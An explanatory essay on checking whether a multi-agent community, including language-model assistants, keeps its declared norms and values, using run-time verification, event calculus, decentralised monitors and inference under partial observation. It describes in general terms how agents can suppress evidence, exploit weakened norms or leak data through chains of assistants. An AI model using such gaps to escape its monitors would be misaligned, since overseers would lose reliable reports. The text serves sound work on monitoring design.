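# Checking whether a deployed multi-agent system behaves according to its declared values

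## Values, norms and behaviour in a mixed community

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act and interact in a shared environment. An agent is anything that acts on its own decisions, such as a person, a robot or a program that buys electricity for a household. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, a dissertation on how institutions regulate such systems, illustrates their range with a nation state, whose agents are all human, a network of sensors controlled by software, and a team of people and robots. A mixed community is a multi-agent system whose members include both people and software agents. Businesses already plan for mixed communities. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026), a set of templates for company software, has one role for programs that use a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) to do a narrow task such as extracting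 data, another for software that plans and learns, and a third for the people who approve and supervise.

The owners or members of a mixed community often say publicly what values it should embody, such as fairness, privacy or safety. These are its declared values. It is hard to tell whether the community behaves according to them once it is running, chiefly because nobody controls all of its members. King mentions phones that pool sound and location readings to detect large crowds. An owner who switches off the microphone to save the battery makes the crowd data worse without attacking anything or damaging any software.

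A value such as fairness is too abstract to check directly, so communities rely mostly on norms. A norm states what an agent must do (an obligation), must not do (a prohibition) or may do (a permission) under given conditions. Many norms also carry a deadline and a sanction (a penalty for violation). *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) adopts this form as a compromise, since it can express a good deal and is still fairly easy to reason about. Permissions need separate handling in any check because an agent violates nothing by leaving one unused. A permission matters mainly when it makes an exception to a prohibition.

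### A mutual-aid community

*Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) describes a small case of mutual aid. uHelp, an app from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, helps people find someone to cover for them at work the next day or lend them chairs for a party. Fairness came up as a value in meetings with prospective users. An association of single parents in Barcelona understood it as a balance of give and take, in which nobody keeps asking for help without ever offering any.

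A program cannot check "balanced give and take" until someone defines it precisely. Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a version that a program can check. The number of times a member asks for help (*r*) must be no more than 125% of the number of times that member has given it (*g*), so *r* ≤ 1.25 × *g*. A member who has helped four times may have made up to five requests.

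The details added below are invented. The community has declared safety and privacy as well as fairness. Some members use software assistants, supplied by several companies, that run on language models. The assistants post requests, accept them and write messages on their owners' behalf. The community has turned the 125% limit into a norm that prohibits requests above the limit, and it has adopted two more norms. A member who accepts a request must deliver the help within 48 hours, because some requests are for food or medicine. Software assistants must not send messages that pass on members' health details. The delivery norm is an obligation with a deadline, and the other two are prohibitions.

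### Blocking violations and responding to them

A community can uphold its norms by regimentation, which makes violations impossible, or by enforcement, which responds to violations once someone detects them. King illustrates both with a railway. A barrier that opens only for ticket holders regiments the norm that passengers must pay before they board. Fining passengers who board without paying enforces it. Further norms can apply if the fine fails, such as a norm that a guard should put a passenger who refuses to pay it off the train.

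Regimentation leaves no violations to detect, but blocking every forbidden action is often difficult or impossible, which *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) gives as the reason researchers developed enforcement. In the mutual-aid community, the app can refuse a request that would take a member over the 125% limit, but it cannot make a neighbour deliver the shopping within 48 hours. The norm on health details can be only partly regimented. A filter can stop a message that names a diagnosis, but it may let through a remark that someone "can't have sugar", and it never receives messages sent outside the app.

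In engineering, blocking an action also doesn't guarantee the intended result. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, considers buildings in which software agents control the heating. A checking layer can refuse commands that break the rules. But the rules mostly concern physical states, such as a room's temperature over several hours, and a disturbance missing from the layer's model of the building can still push the temperature past its limit. Ghoroghi therefore wants monitoring to continue after the layer approves a command.

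Even when regimentation works, it takes choices away from agents. According to *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, sanctions preserve agents' autonomy but may reduce their resources. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) also criticises regimentation for restricting agents' choices and proposes that agents supervise one another instead. This restriction matters most in cases that the rule-makers did not foresee. King gives the example of a driver who needs to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. A car that physically could not exceed the limit would keep the norm but leave the passenger worse off.

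So most communities will leave at least some violations possible and will need a monitor to detect them. A monitor is a person or program that compares a record with the norms and reports a verdict. The record is the time-ordered list of observed actions, messages and states. For the delivery norm, the monitor needs little more than the time stamps of the acceptance and the delivery.

### Three separate questions

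Suppose the monitor finds no violations. It is tempting to conclude that the community is fair, safe and private, but that conclusion runs together three questions:

- Does behaviour keep the norms?
- Do the norms serve the values?
- Does behaviour serve the values?

Norm compliance is the agreement of observed behaviour with the norms in force. It does not show whether the norms serve the values, which people can study before any member has acted. In *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, Osman (2025) describes one way to do this, by treating a norm as something that changes the future states of the world and assessing how far those states promote the value. For gender equality, one might judge a state by the size of the pay gap. Value consistency is the agreement of observed behaviour and its results with the declared values, so judging it requires looking at what actually happened. In *Modelling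 Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno count behaviour as aligned with a value if the resulting state of the world respects, upholds or promotes that value.

Researchers have often studied a system's norms instead of its behaviour. Norms are the traditional means of steering a multi-agent system, and so, as Osman and d'Inverno observe in *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, methods for assessing a whole system's alignment have amounted to assessing its norms. Assessing the norms is enough if agents follow them and if the norms promote the value in the circumstances that actually arise. Either condition can fail without the other. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* presents a design for a supervising program that tracks norm violations and, separately, whether the system meets its overall objectives, and uses both to decide whether the norms need changing. *Institutional AI*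 (2026), a study of collusion between language-model agents in simulated markets, likewise lists norm revision as a separate task from regimentation and enforcement.

In the mutual-aid app, everyone can follow the norms and the value can still fail. Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, imagine that the app gives members credit only when someone has chosen them to help. Some volunteers offer repeatedly, but nobody chooses them. The app then stops them from asking for help, to preserve the balance of give and take.

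In a hypothetical case, Marta offers help twelve times in two months, but each time the person in need chooses somebody else. Because she has given no help, her request limit is 125% of zero, which is zero, and the app refuses her first request. A monitor that checks the request limit will report full compliance, because the app makes violations impossible. Yet the single parents complained about people who ask for help and never offer it, and Marta has offered twelve times.

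Osman and d'Inverno fix the norm by counting offers of help instead of completed help. This lets Marta ask for help, but it also lets a member ask after offering only at hours when nobody needs anything, so the revised norm would need monitoring too.

The 125% limit is better seen as a working interpretation of fairness, which members can find inadequate. If the limit were all that members meant by fairness, Marta's treatment would be fair by definition. Osman and d'Inverno place the general value and its checkable versions at different levels of a structure called a value taxonomy, so that a community can replace a checkable version and keep the value. Their discussion of uHelp with a second community, a group that supports older people, supports this view. Balanced give and take went against the group's values, since the older members mostly ask for help and the volunteers expect to give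 it. Fairness there meant dividing work evenly among the volunteers. The 125% limit would have shut out the older people whom the group existed to help, even if everyone had followed the norms.

Breaking a norm can also serve the value behind it, as familiar cases in medicine show. *Immune Moral Models?* (2021) reviews research on "pro-social rule breaking", Elizabeth Morrison's term for deliberate violations intended to benefit someone else. It reports a 2020 study by Borry and Henderson, which found that emergency medical staff were likely to depart from protocol when the rules did not match a patient's immediate needs, or when a departure would probably improve the outcome. Protocols exist for the sake of patients, so such departures can serve the protocols' purpose. However, the finding concerns what staff were inclined to do, so someone would still have to check whether a particular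 patient did better.

The same thing can happen in the mutual-aid community. Suppose a volunteer, Jordi, has agreed to collect a prescription for a neighbour, and in the 47th hour he notices that the pharmacy has handed over the wrong tablets. Delivering them at once would keep the 48-hour norm, but the neighbour is safer if he violates it by taking them back and bringing the right ones the next morning. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond when users want help getting round a rule, has a category for cases like this, in which someone breaks the letter of a rule but not its spirit. This can happen because the rule-makers did not consider the situation, because the wording is unclear, or because the person on the spot knows something the rule-makers did not, as Jordi does. The study also has a category for the reverse, in which someone follows the text of a rule but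 defeats its purpose.

Jordi's late delivery was a violation, and a monitor should still report it as one. The community should not treat that verdict as proof that he acted against its values, but it also cannot excuse every late delivery that comes with a plausible explanation. Morrison's definition depends on intention, while a record contains only actions, messages and states. A record can include the tablets, the pharmacy's correction and the time of the second delivery, which are better grounds for a judgement than Jordi's account of his motives.

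### Why testing before launch cannot settle the matter

Testing the app and the assistants before launch is useful because an assistant that reveals a diagnosis in a trial will probably reveal one in use. A trial with no such failures is much weaker evidence that the assistant will comply after launch. Ghoroghi draws a contrast with building regulations, where automated checking examines a design document once, before construction. Agents that make decisions every day need their behaviour checked for compliance continuously.

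Part of the difficulty is that the membership changes after launch. King describes open systems, in which the agents change over time, come from many different programmers, and are hard for others to reprogram. In the mutual-aid community, a new member may bring an assistant that did not exist during testing.

The community also cannot make up for this by inspecting each newcomer. Ghoroghi notes that a tenant's software agent will have to deal with agents from unfamiliar vendors, running models whose origin it cannot examine. Even access to the model might not be enough. Earlier researchers studying norms in multi-agent systems could assume a known decision mechanism because they built the agents themselves. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that with language models, the mechanisms may be unknown to the researcher, much as they are with animals.

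Language-model agents also choose many of their steps as they run. Conventional automation calls a fixed sequence of services, which an inspector can read in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that decides to fetch outside data, writes a script to process it and then hands the result to another agent to summarise. Nobody could have specified that path at design time, and whether it complies depends on the whole sequence, including what the other agent does. Health details could leak this way if Marta's assistant tells a volunteer's assistant to leave sugar off the shopping list because she has diabetes, and the volunteer's assistant copies the note into a message to the whole group. Testing either assistant alone might never produce that exchange.

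People and models can also change while the membership stays the same. A supplier may update the model behind an assistant overnight. Members may learn what the app lets them get away with, or fall ill and start asking for more help than they give. A group's definition of a value can change too. In Osman and d'Inverno's example, the single parents see how the older people's group defines fairness, like the idea, and add an even division of work to their own definition. A trial that only compared requests with help given would not have measured how evenly the work is divided. For such reasons, Osman and d'Inverno want a program to assess a system's alignment while it is in use, in addition to the usual offline design work and evaluation.

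## Detecting norm violations in a record of events

The usual method for checking a system while it runs is run-time verification. Someone states a norm in a formal language, and software builds a monitor from it. The monitor receives events from the system, either live or from a stored log, and returns a verdict. Model checking, the main alternative, examines every execution a system could produce, so it needs a description of the system's inner workings. Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, calls run-time verification a black-box technique by comparison, because it needs only behaviour visible from outside. Run-time verification therefore suits the mutual-aid community, where nobody can inspect all the assistants that members bring.

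### Stating the norm

People understand "deliver within 48 hours", but a monitor also needs an explicit statement of when the obligation starts, when it ends and what the exceptions are. In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, Modgil, Oren and colleagues give each norm a type, an activation, a condition, an expiration and a target. In one of their examples, a buyer who learns that goods are in stock has seven days to either cancel the order or accept it and have the finance department pay, unless the supplier goes bankrupt. The bankruptcy exception belongs in the expiration because a supplier may go bankrupt after the obligation has begun.

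The 48-hour norm fits the same form (the exception for withdrawn requests is invented):

- **Type:** obligation.
- **Activation:** a member accepts a request at time *T*.
- **Condition:** the member has delivered the help, or no more than 48 hours have passed since *T*.
- **Expiration:** the member has delivered the help, more than 48 hours have passed, or the person who asked has withdrawn the request.
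- **Target:** the member who accepted.

Members must also agree on which observation counts as delivery. Modgil and colleagues show how a bad choice lets one party cheat another. If a message from the finance department counts as payment, the department can send the message and keep the money. If the supplier's report counts instead, the supplier can get the department punished by not reporting a payment it received. In the app, a volunteer who controls the "delivered" button could press it without delivering anything, and a recipient who controls it could get the volunteer punished by not pressing it.

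### Three verdicts

A monitor has only the record so far, while the community carries on. Linear temporal logic, the standard language for run-time verification, describes infinite sequences of states with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue that a monitor should treat its record as the beginning of such a sequence and not as a complete one. This leads to three verdicts:

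- **Satisfied:** every possible continuation of the record satisfies the norm.
- **Violated:** no possible continuation satisfies it.
- **Inconclusive:** some continuations satisfy it and others do not.

The first two verdicts are final. In *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), which applies such monitors to multi-agent systems, a monitor gives either verdict only when no later event could change it.

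Suppose the community had dropped the deadline and only required members to help eventually. If a volunteer accepted a request three years ago and has done nothing since, the monitor cannot report a violation, however long it waits, because the volunteer could still deliver tomorrow, and that continuation would satisfy the norm. For a single request, the monitor can report "satisfied" once the help arrives. It can never do so for all requests together, because somebody may accept a new request tomorrow and never deliver. Amjad and colleagues use this rule, that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement, as their example of a property on which the verdict is always inconclusive.

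If the norm sets a 48-hour deadline, the verdict becomes "violated" once 48 hours pass without a delivery, because no later event can meet the deadline. Computer scientists call such a norm a safety property, meaning that a finite record is enough to prove any failure. The norm as a whole can never be judged "satisfied" while members keep accepting requests, but each accepted request gets a final verdict within 48 hours.

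A norm is worth checking for this problem before it is adopted. "Volunteers will share the work evenly in the long run" has the same defect as "help eventually", since later months could correct any imbalance. Replacing "in the long run" with "in each calendar month" gives a norm that a monitor can find violated.

Another response is to keep the open-ended norm and accept provisional verdicts. A variant of temporal logic called RV-LTL replaces "inconclusive" with "presumably satisfied" or "presumably violated", judging the record as if it ended now. Amjad and colleagues point out that these verdicts are not guaranteed to be sound. They are also too crude for the mutual-aid community, because the norm "help eventually" would be judged "presumably violated" whether an unfulfilled request was accepted one minute ago or three years ago.

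### A state machine for the 48-hour norm

Modgil and colleagues represent a norm as a small network with five states: abstract, activated, violated, not violated and expired. Each time the norm's activation condition holds, the monitor makes a new copy of the network, so every accepted request has its own copy. The following record is an invented example.

| Time | Event | Effect on the monitor |
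|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Jordi accepts request 1 (shopping) | Copy 1 becomes activated, then not violated |
| Monday 12:00 | Ana accepts request 2 (medicine) | Copy 2 becomes activated, then not violated |
| Tuesday 18:00 | Jordi delivers the shopping | Copy 1 expires from "not violated": fulfilled after 33 hours |
| Wednesday 10:00 | Pau's assistant accepts request 3 (a lift) | Copy 3 becomes activated, then not violated |
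| Wednesday 12:01 | Clock signal | Copy 2 becomes violated, then expires |
| Wednesday 15:00 | Ana delivers the medicine | No change, because copy 2 has expired |
| Wednesday 20:00 | The record ends | Copy 3 is still not violated: pending, with 38 hours left |

Ana's violation is a failure to act, so no member's action marks when it happens. The monitor therefore needs a clock signal. Without one, it would detect the violation only when Ana delivered three hours later, or never if she didn't deliver and nobody else used the app.

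The order of the monitor's checks matters too. At 12:01 on Wednesday, the condition of Ana's obligation fails at the same moment the obligation expires. If the monitor handled the expiry first, copy 2 would expire while still marked "not violated", and Ana's missed deadline would count as a fulfilment. Modgil and colleagues therefore require the monitor to check for violation before expiry. Their example is a traffic warden who must post a penalty notice or call a tow truck before leaving an illegally parked car. A warden who leaves without doing either breaks the obligation and ends it at the same time.

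Request 3 corresponds to the inconclusive verdict, although its state is called "not violated". Counting it as compliant would give two compliant requests out of three, but only one of the two requests with a final verdict complied.

Some norms can move back and forth between the two middle states. Modgil and colleagues give the example of a duty to drive on the left, which a driver can break, obey again and then break again during one journey. The delivery norm cannot, because a late delivery does not undo a missed deadline.

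### What the formal languages can express

Plain temporal logic expresses order and absence well. "No assistant ever sends a message containing health details" is a short formula, provided that another program can recognise health details. Deadlines are more awkward because time is measured in steps, not hours. If each step is one hour, the 48-hour norm becomes a formula that allows delivery now, at the next step, at the step after that, and so on through 48 nested steps. Extensions such as metric temporal logic can state time limits directly. Plain temporal logic also has no variables, so it needs a separate formula for each member and request.

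The event calculus, a logic of events and their effects, handles both problems more easily. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026) describes a version for live monitoring, the Run-Time Event Calculus (RTEC). RTEC rules define fluents, which are properties that change over time. An acceptance could initiate the fluent "pending" for a given volunteer and request, and a delivery could terminate it. The fluent keeps its value between those events by default, so nobody has to write rules for events that leave it unchanged. One pair of rules covers every volunteer and request.

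RTEC also computes the intervals during which a fluent holds, and can subtract one interval from another. If Ana's request was pending for 51 hours and 48 were allowed, subtraction leaves an overdue interval of three hours. That is more useful than a bare "violated" to someone deciding how to respond. RTEC limits the computation needed to update these intervals as events arrive by storing intermediate results and reasoning over a window of the stream. *Reactive Reasoning with the Event Calculus* (2015) tested RTEC on events drawn from surveillance video and found it fast enough for real-time use.

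Neither language on its own states to whom a duty is owed. A social commitment does, because it names a debtor, a creditor and what the debtor must bring about. Ana would be committed to the neighbour who needed the medicine, so a violation would show who needs help now as well as who is at fault. Commitments still need an underlying logic to track them. ComMon, a commitment monitor, uses a form of the event calculus that supports real deadlines, so it has that logic's computational overhead. Commitments are less natural for duties owed to everybody, such as staying within the 125% request limit.

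SCIFF, a logic-programming language, describes compliance by comparing what happened with what should have happened. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) explains its main parts: events that happened, expectations of events that should occur, and rules linking the two. An acceptance at time *T* would create an expectation of a delivery at some time *T′* ≤ *T* + 48 hours. SCIFF also has negative expectations, which suit prohibitions such as the one on health details. A rule can offer alternatives, such as delivering the help or finding a replacement. Each alternative gives the reasoning program another branch to explore, so rules with many alternatives can take a lot of computation. But SCIFF can also form hypotheses about events missing from a log.

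The languages overlap considerably. According to *Self-checking Logical Agents* (2021), the Reactive Event Calculus, the form of event calculus that ComMon uses, grew out of SCIFF. As each new event is added to the history, the program revises its earlier results. For the mutual-aid community, the event calculus seems the best fit for the delivery norm because that norm involves deadlines and variables. A simple temporal formula is enough for the norm on health details.

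### Why monitors can grow exponentially

Temporal logic has the advantage that software can build the monitor from the formula automatically. Leucker sets out the construction, which relies on automata, meaning machines that move between states as they read events:

1. Build one automaton that accepts every infinite sequence satisfying the formula, and another that accepts every infinite sequence violating it.
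2. In each automaton, mark the states from which at least one acceptable continuation exists.
3. Run the record through both. If the first automaton can no longer be in a marked state, the norm is violated. If the second can no longer be in one, the norm is satisfied. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive.
4. Convert both automata so that each is always in exactly one state, and combine them into a single machine that outputs a verdict after every event.

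The first step can cause exponential growth because each state has to encode which parts of the formula still need to come true, and *n* such parts may have 2ⁿ combinations. The fourth step can cause exponential growth again because the original automata may be in several states at once, so the converted machine needs a state for each possible set of states, up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ. With five parts, the upper limits are 32 states after the first step and more than four billion after the fourth. Most formulas stay far below these limits. The last stage also shrinks the machine to the smallest one that gives the same verdicts, but for some formulas even the smallest is enormous.

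Even a simple norm can cause the same problem if the monitor is badly organised. A single machine that tracks 20 open requests needs 2²⁰ states, or about a million, even if it ignores the clock and records only whether each request is pending or finished. Twenty copies of the five-state network, one per request, can track the same requests.

Formula progression avoids building the whole machine in advance. After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula into whatever remains to be satisfied. "Eventually delivered" becomes "true" when the delivery occurs and otherwise stays unchanged. A complicated formula can grow exponentially through repeated rewriting. Amjad and colleagues report that simplifying it after each step keeps it manageable in most practical cases, though pathological cases remain.

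Simplification affects the verdicts as well as the speed. "At the next step, Ana will be at home or Ana will not be at home" is true whatever happens, so the correct verdict is "satisfied" immediately. A simplifier that looks at one moment at a time misses this until the next step arrives. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) notes that computing exact verdicts is PSPACE-complete, which means computer scientists widely believe that no fast general method exists. It describes a polynomial-time alternative that fails to recognise some formulas as always true or always false. This is unlikely to matter much for norms as short as the community's, but it becomes a serious constraint when a single formula combines many conditions.

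### Central and decentralised monitors

The discussion so far has assumed a central design, in which every device sends its events to one monitor. In a decentralised design, several monitors each observe part of the system and exchange the information they need to reach a verdict. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, use cars to motivate the decentralised design. A seat-belt warning depends on sensors in different seats, and constant reports from all of them would crowd a network that critical components also use.

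Bauer and Falcone's method adapts formula progression. When a formula mentions a fact that a monitor cannot observe, the monitor replaces it with an obligation to check that fact for an earlier step. It then sends the rewritten formula to a monitor that can observe the fact. This exchange delays the verdict. In their worked example, three facts, each visible to a different monitor, must all be true at the same moment. All three become true at step 1, but no monitor can report success until step 3. Bauer and Falcone prove that the delay in steps never exceeds the number of monitors.

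They also compared the two designs in simulations with three monitors. On randomly generated formulas, the decentralised design needed about a quarter as many messages as the central one, but took 5% to 19% more steps on average to reach a verdict. On formulas modelled on common specifications, it needed 4% to 22% as many messages, with a delay of less than 1%. The comparison somewhat favours decentralisation, because every component in the central design sent a message at every step, even when nothing relevant had happened.

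For the mutual-aid community, a delay of a few messages is trivial next to a 48-hour deadline. Privacy is a better reason to decentralise. A central monitor for the norm on health details would have to collect everyone's messages, and would therefore store the same information that the norm is meant to protect. A monitor attached to each assistant could check outgoing messages without exchanging data with the others. The delivery norm needs evidence from two places if the volunteer's phone records the acceptance and the recipient's phone records the delivery. A sensible design might therefore check health details locally and deliveries centrally.

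Events from separate devices can also reach the record in an arbitrary order. If Ana and Jordi deliver to different people at almost the same time, neither delivery affects the other, so the verdict should not depend on which one is recorded first. Leucker proposes a temporal logic that guarantees the same verdict for every order of independent actions. However, as formulas become more complex, the size of the monitor can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on).

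Bauer and Falcone's limit on the delay assumes that every message arrives by the next step, but phones lose their connection, and a member may have reason to block a message. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) study norms whose violation shows up only in evidence from at least two sources. They prove that if someone can suppress messages, no monitor can always give a definite and correct answer by its deadline. Their proof compares two cases, one where an event occurs but its message is blocked and one where the event never occurs. The monitor receives the same evidence in both, so any definite answer is wrong in one of them.

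The monitor therefore needs an "unknown" verdict, distinct from "inconclusive" in temporal logic. Request 3 is inconclusive because its verdict depends on events that haven't happened yet, and it will be settled within 38 hours. If a confirmation of delivery has gone missing, the uncertainty is about the past, and waiting may never resolve it.

### From assumed monitors to working ones

Researchers who surveyed multi-agent research in 2018 found that most platforms treated the monitor as an abstract component and seldom implemented it. Influential platforms such as Islander, MOISE+ and Ameli often lacked a concrete monitor, and often lacked even a well-defined logic for one. Exceptions included ComMon and SOCS-SI, a tool that used SCIFF to check agents' messages. Modgil and colleagues had also built a proof-of-concept monitor for software agents working under an aerospace contract.

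The tools have improved since then. Kouvaras and colleagues report that RTEC now runs faster than several competing systems, including jREC, an earlier event-calculus monitor. It also handles late events and rules that depend on each other in a circle, both common in multi-agent systems. Kekatos and colleagues built a layered monitor in which each device checks what it can and a coordinator combines evidence from nearby devices. They tested it on a swarm of robots whose plans came from a language model. In tests with deliberate faults, the monitor never reported full compliance when missing evidence hid a violation, whereas a simpler coordinator did so three times. Developers have also built policy engines for language-model agents. But RTEC is still a separate reasoning program, so the community's developers would have to connect it to the app's events themselves.

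Somebody would also have to write the rules. Domain experts often lack training in formal languages, and machine-learning methods that infer rules need labelled examples of violations, which are scarce. Kouvaras and colleagues address this with genRTEC, which prompts a language model to turn short descriptions in ordinary language into RTEC rules. RTEC then applies the rules to live events, because using the language model for that would be too slow and expensive for large streams. In tests on e-commerce, voting and argumentation protocols and four other domains, the generated rules predicted events accurately when judged against hand-written rules, and they did not slow RTEC down.

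The researchers sorted the errors in the rules into classes and estimated how much work a person would need to correct them. A rule can run without crashing and still misstate the norm, for instance by leaving out the exception for withdrawn requests. The community could catch some of these mistakes by running new rules on short records with known answers. On the record above, correct rules should find one fulfilment, one violation and one pending request. Adding a fourth request, withdrawn after ten hours, would test the exception.

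## Monitoring when some actions are not observed

Even correct rules fail if the record lacks the events they depend on. In the mutual-aid community, neighbours hand over shopping on doorsteps and assistants can send messages outside the app. If the record shows no delivery from Ana after 48 hours, she may still have delivered on time, and the neighbour may have forgotten to press the "delivered" button.

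A partial monitor is one that cannot tell certain histories apart. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe any monitor by the set of histories it considers possible. If the actual history is *r*, the monitor returns a set *m*(*r*). An ideal monitor returns *r* alone. A partial monitor sometimes returns other histories as well, and its verdict depends on what they have in common:

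- **Violation:** every history in the set violates the norm.
- **Compliance:** every history in the set complies.
- **Unknown:** some violate the norm and others comply.

If the set of possible histories always includes the true one, the monitor never reports a false violation, because it reports a violation only when every possible history contains one. It can still miss violations. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), present the whole field as reasoning from partial information.

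Researchers have proposed three remedies: combining several monitors, weakening the norm until the monitor can check it, and inferring the missing actions from the rest of the record.

### Combining monitors

When two monitors share their evidence, a history stays possible only if neither rules it out, so the combined set is the intersection *m*₁(*r*) ∩ *m*₂(*r*). In an invented example, modelled on an abstract one from Bulling and colleagues, exactly one of two volunteers, Ana or Jordi, should visit a frail neighbour each morning. There are four possible histories: both go, only Ana goes, only Jordi goes, or neither goes. Each volunteer's phone shows only whether its owner went, so neither phone alone can establish whether exactly one of them did. Together, the phones leave one possible history, so the verdict is always definite.

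The phones have to share what each observed, not a summary. If a single monitor reported only whether both volunteers went, a "no" could mean that one went, which complies, or that neither did, which doesn't. One yes-or-no monitor can sort histories into at most two groups, while *k* of them together can produce up to 2ᵏ.

Bulling and colleagues prove that a combination of monitors works if and only if it distinguishes every violating history from every compliant one. If no device registers what happens on the doorstep, adding monitors for messages, payments and request times will not reveal whether Ana delivered. Continuous location tracking might, but it would reduce the privacy that the community has declared as a value.

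Checking the condition in advance is also PSPACE-complete and, like model checking, needs a description of the system that the community doesn't have. The method also relies on each monitor keeping the true history in its set. If one monitor rules it out, whether through a noisy sensor or deliberate misreporting, the intersection loses it too, however good the other monitors are.

### Weakening the norm

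Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, leave the monitor unchanged and replace the norm with one that the monitor can always check. Any agent that breaks the replacement must also have broken the original, so the monitor will miss some violations of the original but never penalise an agent that complied with it. The best replacement is the one that leaves the fewest violations undetected.

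In their example, cars travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph on a road with a 60 mph limit. The camera can tell only whether a car is going faster than 70, so it cannot distinguish 70 from 60. The original norm forbids both 70 and 80, but the best replacement norm forbids only 80, so a driver doing 70 breaks the limit without penalty.

The general method resolves every doubt in the agent's favour. It replaces each part of the norm with a description the monitor can check. This description is either narrower than the original, covering only the cases that certainly fit it, or wider, covering every case that might.

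| Part of the norm | In an obligation | In a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Condition that triggers it | Narrower | Narrower |
| Required or forbidden behaviour | Wider | Narrower |
| Deadline | Narrower | Wider |

The deadlines differ because passing a deadline puts an agent in breach of an unmet obligation, whereas it releases an agent from a prohibition.

Suppose the mutual-aid app recorded only the day of each acceptance and delivery. If Jordi accepts a request at 09:00 on Monday, his 48 hours end at 09:00 on Wednesday, so a delivery on Wednesday could be on time or late. The best norm the monitor can check is "deliver by the end of the second day after accepting". The monitor would then flag a delivery on Thursday but not one at 20:00 on Wednesday, which is 11 hours late.

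Sometimes no useful replacement norm exists. If the camera could detect only whether a car was moving, any norm it could check that caught speeding drivers would also catch innocent ones. The computation can also become too large, because the number of situations to consider may double with each extra yes-or-no observation. Alechina and colleagues show that the problem itself is hard, so a better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this growth. Natalia Criado and Jose Such point out in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* that people often cannot change the norm, for instance when it is a law governing online trade.

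Agents may also adapt to the weakened norm. Alechina and colleagues want norm-aware agents to know which norms are actually in force, so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. But drivers who learn that the camera isn't triggered at 70 mph have a reason to drive at 70. A community that monitors a weakened norm should therefore report its results in terms of that norm. For example, it could report that nobody delivered after the second day, but not that nobody delivered late, which might be false.

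### Inferring the missing actions

Criado and Such reconstruct the actions that the monitor missed, without changing the norm or the monitor. An unseen action often has visible effects. For example, the authorities may never observe a black-market sale, but they can detect the money laundering that follows.

Their worked example has three robots, r1, r2 and r3, in a building with six offices, *a* to *f*. Each robot moves along a corridor at every step. A robot must not move into an office that another robot occupies when the step begins. Cameras cover only the corridors between *a* and *b*, *b* and *c*, and *b* and *f*. The monitor knows the map and the starting positions.

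| Robot | Start | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | *a* | To *b* (seen) | To *c* (seen) |
| r2 | *d* | To *a* (unseen) | To *e* (unseen) |
| r3 | *e* | To *a* (unseen) | To *b* (seen) |

In the first step, r2 and r3 both break the norm by moving into *a*, where r1 is when the step begins. An ordinary monitor, which judges only the actions it observes, detects neither violation. It sees only r1 moving into *b*, which is empty. (r3's second move breaks the norm too, because r1 is still in *b* when that step begins, but a camera covers that corridor.)

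The monitor can reconstruct the first step as follows:

1. **List the possible moves.** Corridors from *d* lead to *a* and *e*, so r2 has two possible moves. Corridors from *e* lead to *a*, *d* and *f*, so r3 has three.
2. **Use the later sighting.** In the second step, a camera sees r3 leave *a*. r3 must therefore have been in *a* at the end of the first step, which rules out *d* and *f*.
3. **Judge r3.** It moved from *e* to *a* while r1 was there, so it broke the norm.
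4. **Judge r2.** No camera sees r2 afterwards, so it may have gone to *a* or to *e*. When the step began, r1 was in *a* and r3 was in *e*. r2 broke the norm whichever way it went.

Criado and Such call r3's violation "identified", because the monitor can determine the exact action, and r2's violation "discovered", because it can determine only that some violation took place. The distinction matters for sanctions because their algorithm records a discovered violation as one of the possible moves, which may be the wrong one. In this example it records a move to *e*, although r2 went to *a*. If the possible violations carry different penalties, they suggest that a system with a presumption of innocence should assume the least serious one.

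It is also unclear whether r2 deserves a penalty, since it had no legal move. Criado and Such set aside questions of responsibility but note that these cases can reveal a badly designed norm. An agent may also have put itself in a position where every option is forbidden.

The conclusion about r2 depends on the assumption that every robot moves at every step. If r2 could have waited in *d*, it might have complied, and the verdict would be "unknown". The conclusion about r3 would not change, because r3 could not have reached *a* without moving.

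### What silence in the record proves

Before reconstructing any unobserved actions, a monitor that sees an agent perform a required action can conclude that the agent fulfilled the obligation. If it doesn't see the action, it cannot report a violation, because the agent may have performed it unobserved. For a prohibition, seeing the forbidden action proves a violation, but not seeing it doesn't prove compliance. In Criado and Such's model, the monitor can conclude that an agent violated an obligation or complied with a prohibition only when it knows what every agent did.

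Counting only the cases with a definite verdict can badly distort a compliance rate. The delivery norm would have a rate of 100%, because every definite verdict on it is a fulfilment, and the norm about health details would have a rate of 0%, because every definite verdict on it is a violation. Neither rate would be good evidence of how members behave, so the community should also publish the number of unknown cases.

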